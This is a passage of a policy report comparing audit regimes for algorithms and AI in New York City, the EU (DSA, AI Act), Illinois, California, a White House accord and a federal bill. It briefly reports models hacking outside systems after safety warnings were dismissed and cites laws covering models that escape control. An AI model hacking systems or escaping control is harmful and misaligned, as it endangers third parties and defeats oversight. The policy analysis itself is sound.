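The department now has more capacity and a more aggressive leader. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in the year. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, that the department has a new research and analytics division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use.

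The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* adds that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

It is unclear whether any of this has affected employers that ignore Local Law 144. The new division's best-known success so far is in another field. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that it helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers. That is about 240 times the theoretical maximum one employer could be fined in a year under the hiring law. The comparison is rough because the DoorDash money went to workers and wasn't a fine. Still, a department that has to choose its cases could reasonably leave hiring audits until later.

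### How much better enforcement would fix

Weak enforcement is only one of four reasons why the law has achieved so little, though it makes the other three worse:

| Cause | What better enforcement could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | Find missing audits and notices, and fine the employers responsible | Low fines for large companies |
| Narrow definition | Check employers' claims about how they use scores | Employers that really do give more weight to something else stay exempt |
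| Thin audit standard | Reject audits with missing dates or wrongly calculated ratios | A correct audit can still use the median, ignore age and lead to no repair |
| Employers' legal advice | Make it riskier to withhold an audit | A published bad result can still help someone sue |

The definition is partly an enforcement problem, because an investigator could check an employer's claim to be exempt by comparing the tool's scores with the recruiters' decisions to see how often they differed. But if the claim were true, the department could do nothing more, and other employers might rewrite their procedures to qualify for the exemption. Wright and colleagues would instead have the law cover any system that produces a simple score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result. That would remove the exemption, but it would also require audits of some tools that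 hardly affect anyone's chances.

Legal advice is harder to counter. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may tell a client with a bad audit that withholding it is safer than handing evidence to a federal regulator or a rejected applicant. The size of the penalties alone doesn't explain this advice. In a federal case they cite, the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled for $365,000, less than the city's theoretical yearly maximum. The difference is probably in the chance of having to pay. If the chance of being caught is 1 per cent, the expected cost of the city's maximum is about $5,500. Stronger enforcement would change this calculation more than fixing any other cause on the list. iTutorGroup's software rejected older applicants, a kind of bias the city's audits don't have to test for.

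Legal privilege can also keep an early warning confidential. DLA Piper suggests employers consider having outside counsel review their existing audits under privilege.

A legal safe harbour could make employers more willing to publish their audits by limiting how others may use bad results against them. But it would also weaken cases brought under other laws, which are the main way a published audit could lead to a fix.

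Strict enforcement would probably lead employers to publish many more audits, including some with bad results, and discrimination lawsuits could then force some employers to fix or drop their tools. That would be a real but uneven improvement, because it would depend on someone noticing the results and having the money to sue. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, which would at least spare investigators searching hundreds of websites. State legislators have proposed bills that would go further by letting applicants sue the tools' developers and vendors as well as employers.

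The law has had some effect despite weak enforcement, since a few employers say they have stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city. Nobody knows whether their applicants are better off, and the law doesn't require audits of the human recruiters who make the decisions instead.

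## Audit duties in European Union law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, requires the largest ones to hire an independent auditor every year. The AI Act, by contrast, lets most providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance, under the supervision of public authorities. DSA audits cover platforms, but auditors also have to examine a good deal of AI, including the recommender systems that choose what each user sees.

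### The yearly audit of large platforms

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces the rules against them. Unlike an employer in New York, a platform therefore can't declare itself exempt. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines. A service's duties begin four months after the Commission notifies it, and its first audit must be complete within a year after that, so ChatGPT's first audit should be complete by about the end of 2027.

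Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, makes the company pay for the audit. It sets these limits on the auditor:

- It can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and can't do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It can audit the same company for at most ten years in a row.
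- Its fee can't depend on the result.

The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) extend this access to staff, subcontractors and the environments where engineers test algorithms. They also forbid the company to influence the auditor's methods or conclusions. The two sides must attach their contract to the audit report, though the company can remove confidential information from the public version. METR had none of these rights when it investigated OpenAI's agents.

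However, the company still chooses its auditor and checks whether the auditor is independent. Ten years is also a long time for an auditor to keep a client. Pollution auditors in Gujarat still filed dishonest reports even though they could stay with a plant for only three years.

For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" comes with recommendations and a deadline. The company then has a month to set out what it will do, and it can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. It must publish the audit report within three months, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but it must first establish a breach of the DSA, because a negative opinion alone is not enough.

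The audit criteria are a weak point. Many of the DSA's duties use open terms, such as "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect children. The company gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor is supposed to base the audit criteria on them. If the company meets its benchmarks but the auditor doubts them, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments" under the rules. Low benchmarks could therefore make the audit easier to pass.

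### Who did the audits and what they found

Three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that many of the accountancy firms already had relationships with the platforms. This is legal if the earlier work was unrelated to the audited matters, but it gives a firm more business to lose.

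The results improved in the second round, published in late 2025, according to KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026):

| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but KPMG is itself one of the auditors. The three shares also add up to 100 per cent in both years, so they seem to leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. If an auditor stops judging a duty that a platform used to fail, the share of negative opinions falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

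The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. FTI, which audited X, was the only auditor in the first round of audits to give negative opinions on these duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising and content moderation affected these risks. X said that it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but it could not produce the written assessment.

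X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. It then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The DSA doesn't require a company to keep its auditor, so a company could change firms to get rid of critical findings, though X may have had other reasons for the change.

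BDO was following the advice of the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group advises auditors that they should often withhold a conclusion when the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being held liable if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on systemic risk at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

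In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over unsafe and counterfeit goods (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress had failed to assess and reduce the risks properly, the subject its first auditor had declined to judge. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. If auditors stay silent whenever the Commission investigates, their reports will be least informative about the platforms with the most serious suspected problems.

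The third round began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the auditor FTI found for the second year running that Pornhub was failing to protect minors. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but it can't force Pornhub to act.

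#### How old the findings are

FTI's audit of X covered the year to 23 August 2024 and was published about three months later. The second auditor's report, published by X (2025), covers the period to 30 June 2025 and came out that November. Each audit has to start where the previous one stopped, so there are no gaps between them. But if X introduced a fault in July 2025, the first audit to cover it would be published in late 2026, well over a year later. Audits on this schedule can hold a company to account for past conduct, but users can't rely on them to describe the current algorithm.

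### Why researchers find the audits shallow

Auditors have mostly applied the methods of financial auditing to algorithms. They read policies, interview managers, watch staff carry out procedures and repeat some of the checks. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok dealt with recommender systems and with advertising aimed at children or based on sensitive data. The auditors used inconsistent methods for the same duties, and their work lacked technical depth.

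An auditor can learn little from a written control about what an algorithm does to a particular user. In an earlier study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave test accounts the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed them, although the accounts had never posted a comment. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok explains its recommendations would have missed that these explanations were false.

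Solarova and colleagues propose using automated accounts that behave like real users, for example 15-year-olds, and recording which advertisements the accounts receive. The researchers develop such methods themselves, so they have an interest in seeing them adopted. But the Commission's rules already call for tests of algorithms and give scraping and adversarial testing as examples. The auditors therefore had the authority to do much of this in the first round.

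Other researchers found similar problems with simpler duties. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked that eight platforms let influencers label their paid posts. All eight passed, though the auditors interpreted the duty differently and some checked it more rigorously than others. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) studied the audits of 19 services and found significant difficulties in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. Albert adds that the reports describe their methods and evidence so vaguely that the work is hard to judge. This is partly because the law sets no precise standard of evidence, although a rigid one could become outdated as platforms change.

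### How the Commission used X's audit

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. It did not publish its decision. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the public can read the decision only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. The decision shows in unusual detail what a regulator does with an audit.

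One of the three breaches concerned the public archive of advertisements that large platforms must keep. X argued that its auditor had reached a positive conclusion on this duty. In *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission replied that audits inform its work but that it does not have to accept their outcome "at face-value". The Commission's own tests showed that X made users wait 200 seconds for search results that could have arrived in 15. A French study searched the archive for a sample of advertisements and found only 58 per cent of them.

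The Commission rejected FTI's conclusion but cited two of the auditor's observations against X. FTI had been unable to get data through the archive's automated interface, and had called the search results "overly challenging for the average user". The Commission still relied mainly on its own tests, outside research and X's answers to its questions.

FTI's positive conclusion is more worrying than one from a lenient firm would be, because FTI was the strictest auditor of the first round. It noticed important defects in the archive and still passed it. X disputed the Commission's findings and argued that the law was unclear, so FTI may have interpreted the law more leniently than the Commission did. Either way, a company can't rely on a positive audit to protect it from a fine.

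The Commission also ordered a new audit. X had to submit a plan for repairing its advertising archive and its system for giving data to researchers, including a commitment to have an independent auditor check the repairs. The plan had to name the auditor and set out the method, timing and follow-up. This audit is narrower than the yearly one, and X knows that the Commission is waiting for the results.

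X argued more generally that companies will put less detail in platforms' own risk assessments if the Commission uses them as evidence. The same could happen to audits, as it apparently did in New York, where some employers paid for an audit and then withheld it. The DSA limits the problem by requiring publication and giving the Commission other ways to collect evidence, but a company can still hire an auditor who writes less down.

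### Self-checks for high-risk AI

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. It classes tools for screening job applicants as high-risk, so the hiring-tool vendor would have to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight before selling its tool in the EU. A conformity assessment is the Act's process for confirming that the tool meets these requirements.

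For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself through a procedure called "internal control". The vendor would check three things:

- that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
- that its technical documentation shows the tool complies
- that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

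The provider would then sign a declaration of conformity and register the tool in an EU database. The procedure is a weak form of internal audit because it doesn't require the people who check the tool to be separate from those who built it.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside check by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The provider can choose internal control instead if it fully applies official European standards or specifications that cover the requirements. If these don't exist, or the provider applies only part of them, it must use a notified body. Outside checks could therefore become optional for most biometric systems once the standards are complete.

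A notified body can inspect training data and run its own tests. If other methods are not enough, it can also get access to the model, including its parameters. The provider normally chooses the notified body, so the commercial pressure remains, although a government has approved the bodies it can choose from. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often already involve a notified body.

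#### Why lawmakers chose self-assessment

The Act's preamble accepts that outside assessment is important for complex and risky systems but limits it "at least in an initial phase", citing the current experience of professional product certifiers and the different kinds of risk. Few certifiers, who are used to testing whether machines can injure people, have tested whether software treats older applicants fairly. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other high-risk uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

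Assessors are in short supply, but self-assessment gives people little reason to train more of them. The EU's data protection authorities argued in 2021 that high-risk AI should generally need an outside assessment before it is sold. They had a good point about uses such as hiring, because a rejected applicant usually can't see the vendor's documentation and so can't tell whether its self-assessment was careful.

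National authorities are supposed to provide the missing check. They can demand the documentation and the data, and in some circumstances the source code. They can also order a provider to fix or withdraw a system. Breaches of the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But an authority has to decide which systems to examine, and it won't have an outside auditor's report to help it choose.

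Self-assessment does have an advantage in speed. A provider has to repeat it after a "substantial modification" rather than on a fixed date, so the provider could not rebuild its model and rely on last year's result, as it could in New York. However, the provider is the first to judge whether a change is substantial. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

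#### The new timetable

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, largely because the technical standards were late. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates:

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
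| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Nobody has yet had to carry out internal control for a hiring tool, so there are no results to compare with the platform audits.

### Outside tests of the most capable models

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. They must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act itself lets them use internal or outside testers. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details, and providers can follow it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

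Under that chapter, companies have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own tests. A company can rely on its own tests alone if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a suitable assessment, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

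Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Testing every small update from the beginning would waste the time of scarce experts, and a company can't hire suitable evaluators if none are available. But in both cases, the company is the first to judge whether the exception applies. The chapter gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a proper search. A company that starts its search shortly before a release will be tempted to decide that nobody suitable was available.

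A company that uses an exception must explain why to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can challenge a weak explanation, though the public may never see it.

Commitment 8 of the same chapter, on responsibility inside the company, requires someone to assure the board, or another suitable independent body, that the company's methods for assessing and reducing the risks are adequate. The chapter suggests a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit function, and requires outside assurance only "as appropriate". This arrangement closely resembles the internal audit function that Schuett recommended, and it gives developers without such a function a reason to create one. But the auditor's conclusions go to the board, and the chapter doesn't require the company to publish them.

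#### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can request documents from a provider, and it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

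An expert appointed this way would be much more independent than a DSA auditor, because the developer would have no say in the choice. The evaluation would also start when the AI Office had a reason to investigate, so it could examine a new danger without waiting for a yearly audit.

The power to fine under the AI Act is only four months old, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement could also be slow. Under the DSA, the Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took almost two years to impose a fine for breaches it considered obvious. A case of the same length opened under the AI Act in August 2026 would end in summer 2028, by which time the developer might have replaced the model several times.

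### Enforced audit and supervised self-assessment compared

The DSA has been far better than New York's hiring law at getting companies to publish audits. All 19 services that the Commission first designated published reports in each of the first two rounds. The Commission knows which companies owe it a report, and the fines are large enough for a multinational to take seriously. This is good evidence that an enforced mandate produces audits. The evidence that these audits make platforms safer is much weaker, because X and Pornhub both rejected important findings and the Commission had to build its case against X largely by itself.

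Supervised self-assessment would depend even more on the regulator. Because the DSA made both reports public, Albert could show that X had replaced a critical auditor. If the hiring-tool vendor replaced a critical employee before its internal check, the public would see the same signed declaration as before. A regulator might find out, but only if it chose to investigate that vendor.

The two laws have never covered the same kind of system at the same time, so Europe's experience cannot directly show which works better. So far, it supports having a regulator with its own investigators more strongly than relying on internal or external audits without one. An external audit can still make that regulator's work easier, as FTI's failed test of X's archive did, even when the auditor's conclusion is wrong.

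## Audit laws and pledges in the United States

The United States has no federal law that requires audits of AI developers. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require them, starting in 2028. California then set rules for AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, and six companies promised the White House they would use outside auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would impose a stronger audit requirement than any of these.

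| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; criteria due by 2028, registry by 2029 | Voluntary pledge | Before House committees |
| Who must be audited? | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Nobody | The six signatories, by their own promise | Frontier developers above set levels of revenue and AI spending |
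| Who may audit? | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Registered auditors; the state can also designate expert ones | An independent "auditor or evaluator", not defined | The same as in Illinois, plus a federally licensed body for the largest developers |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | By agreement | Not specified | For licensed bodies, unredacted records at any time |
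| Who sees the result? | The public and the state, with redactions | The client | A committee of the company's board | The public and the authorities, with redactions |
| Enforcer | Illinois Attorney General | A state agency, which oversees the auditors | None | US Attorney General and participating states |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Removal from the registry | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

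### The Illinois mandate

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its audit duty applies to a company that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

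The law deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escape control. The law would not cover the hiring-tool vendor, no matter how biased its tool was.

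Each covered developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, and must then follow it. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. A developer could therefore pass with a weak framework, as long as it followed that framework. It could also weaken the framework later, but outsiders would be able to see this because the developer would have to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

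#### Who may do the audit

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make any payment depend on the audit's result.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. A ban on financial interests does little about an auditor's hope of being hired again. It is also unclear how the ban would apply to favours such as METR's free use of OpenAI's models.

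Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn enough about frontier models by 2028.

#### What the auditor sees and reports

Developers must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the Act. To protect secrets, they can require the auditor to work on their premises, sign confidentiality agreements, and accept limits on taking notes and copying or removing material.

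These limits make sense when a stolen file could help a rival or a criminal. But an auditor who can't copy a log may struggle to prove later what it contained, and a second auditor can't easily repeat the work. The developer is also the first to decide what is "reasonably necessary", and an auditor who disagreed would have to object to their own client.

The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
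- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the people who worked on the audit
- how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have
- the methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature.

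This list should make an Illinois report easier to judge than Europe's first platform audits. Assessing internal controls also gives an outsider a reason to ask whether anyone at the company can stop a release.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It also sends a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, so even the enforcer first sees a version the company has edited. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. An investigator may be able to obtain the full report, but only with a reason to request it.

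#### What a breach would cost

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, through a civil lawsuit. People who are harmed can't sue under it. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum penalties compare like this:

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% |
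| FRONTIER Act, one violation that lasts a year | $365 million | 0.73% |
| EU AI Act, breach by a general-purpose model's provider | $1.5 billion | 3% |

Such a company takes in $3 million about every half hour. The Attorney General might find several violations at once, but the total would probably still be small.

The penalty may still be large enough to make companies get audits. A limited external audit would cost less than the first fine, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The state also expects a copy of the report and would easily notice if it were missing, so in the simple deterrence model the chance of being caught without an audit is close to 100 per cent.

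The fines give a large developer little financial reason to delay a release because of an audit's findings. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so a delay that cost it 3 per cent of one day's revenue would be more expensive than the largest fine. A developer that cared only about money would pay for the audit and release the model whatever the audit found. Bad publicity might deter it, if the damaging findings were not redacted from the report.

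Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the scheme. This should help the state avoid the lack of resources that New York City's department complained about.

#### How well the audits can keep up

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 7 July 2026, nearly 18 months before its audit requirement begins. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release nine new versions in that time. The audits will then take place only once a year.

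Other parts of the law require faster reporting. Developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and large ones must send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But the developer writes all of these reports itself, and an outside auditor might not check them until months later.

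### Why SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no audit duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover much the same developers as the Illinois law and require similar frameworks and incident reports. On outside checks, they require only that large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so a developer can comply with very little outside checking if that is all it promises.

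Legislators in California and New York considered compulsory audits, but neither state enacted them. In California, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly outside audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected mainly to rules based on a model's size and cost instead of how people use it. SB 53, a narrower bill, focused on disclosure. One draft would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly audit, but this was later removed.

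The reason was probably political. After the veto, a bill that asked companies to publish their plans was easier to pass than one that let outsiders inspect them. Industry groups had also argued for years that there were too few standards and auditors. That was a reasonable objection to requiring audits immediately, but a weaker one to requiring them from 2030. The large majorities in Illinois suggest that the objection was much less persuasive by 2026, although legislators may also have found the audits easier to accept because they were still some way off.

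### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization" (IVO), a title for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the audited company's control. IVOs may take payment from that company at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO must report its methods and any relevant funding changes to the agency and the legislature every year.

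The law states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. An audit may still help a company that is sued. Under SB 813, the fact that an auditor followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. If the hiring-tool vendor passed such an audit, it could tell the court, but a rejected applicant could still win. This avoids the broad legal protection for shallow audits that Brundage and colleagues warned against.

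The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering, according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. It defines an AI auditor as someone who audits on behalf of a third party, so a company's own audit staff appear to be exempt.

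Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Registered auditors can't audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. Registering involves supplying information and paying a yearly fee, so it makes auditors easier to identify and punish but doesn't prove they are any good.

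Legislators weakened one of AB 1405's independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with the client days after signing a favourable report, though the general rule on conflicts of interest might prohibit an obvious arrangement between them.

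Illinois requires developers to be audited but has no list of approved auditors. California will approve auditors, known as IVOs, without requiring developers to use them. A developer could hire a California IVO to help show that its auditor is competent under Illinois law. However, California's criteria are not due until the day the Illinois requirement begins, and its registry is due a year later.

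### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. Meta signed the accord, although it had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

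Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies promised:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
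3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This is a sensible structure, similar to the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added. The board committee would hear from the external auditor as well as the company's own staff, so a manager could less easily hide a bad result. The need for this was evident on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

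#### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX appears in the list in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
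| 31 December 2026 | Have an external auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards of its own that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is keeping its promises |

There is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, agree to begin in the summer and still meet the hiring deadline. It would not need to have minimum standards for the auditor to check until a month after hiring. The company writes those standards itself, and by then it may know how strict its auditor is likely to be.

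The auditor's job has become less clear as well. In the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is a different task. An auditor that ran a few tests on each new model would arguably be monitoring its safety, but would learn little about whether the company's managers listen to warnings.

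The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies keep their word, they will have external auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But six large companies are looking for auditors at the same time, and qualified people are scarce.

#### What supporters and critics say

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said safety and innovation don't conflict. Two signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, were more cautious and called the accord a start.

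Trump also gave a practical reason for self-regulation, saying that outsiders would find it hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex (quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Few outsiders have the skills, but the accord itself calls for an outsider to judge the companies' controls, so complexity can't be a decisive objection to outside scrutiny.

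Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the risks would fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. US law does sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, and the Federal Trade Commission handles many such cases. Trump did not include the commission among the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

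Desai (2026) makes a narrower criticism in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*. The accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might even hire as its auditor the firm that helped design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent checks on the auditors' work.

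Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business if the companies had to use accredited firms. The criticism is still correct, because the accord's promises don't forbid financial interests or payment by result, which even the fairly basic independence rule in the Illinois law forbids.

The accord allows for later "laws or regulations", so it could either lead to a mandate or replace one. A year of voluntary audits would give legislators examples to learn from, but also a reason to say that a law is no longer needed. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If that board asked to see the audit reports, the promises would have more force.

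### Bills that would go further

#### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, are sponsoring the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would impose two kinds of outside checks on developers, depending on their size over the previous 36 months.

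A developer would count as "large" if it had gross revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Because the revenue threshold is lower than in Illinois, the requirement would cover some well-funded laboratories that Illinois misses. A laboratory with almost no revenue would be exempt from both, however dangerous its models were.

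Federal rules would also set minimum contents for the frameworks. This would narrow the main gap in the Illinois law, which lets a developer pass an audit by promising very little.

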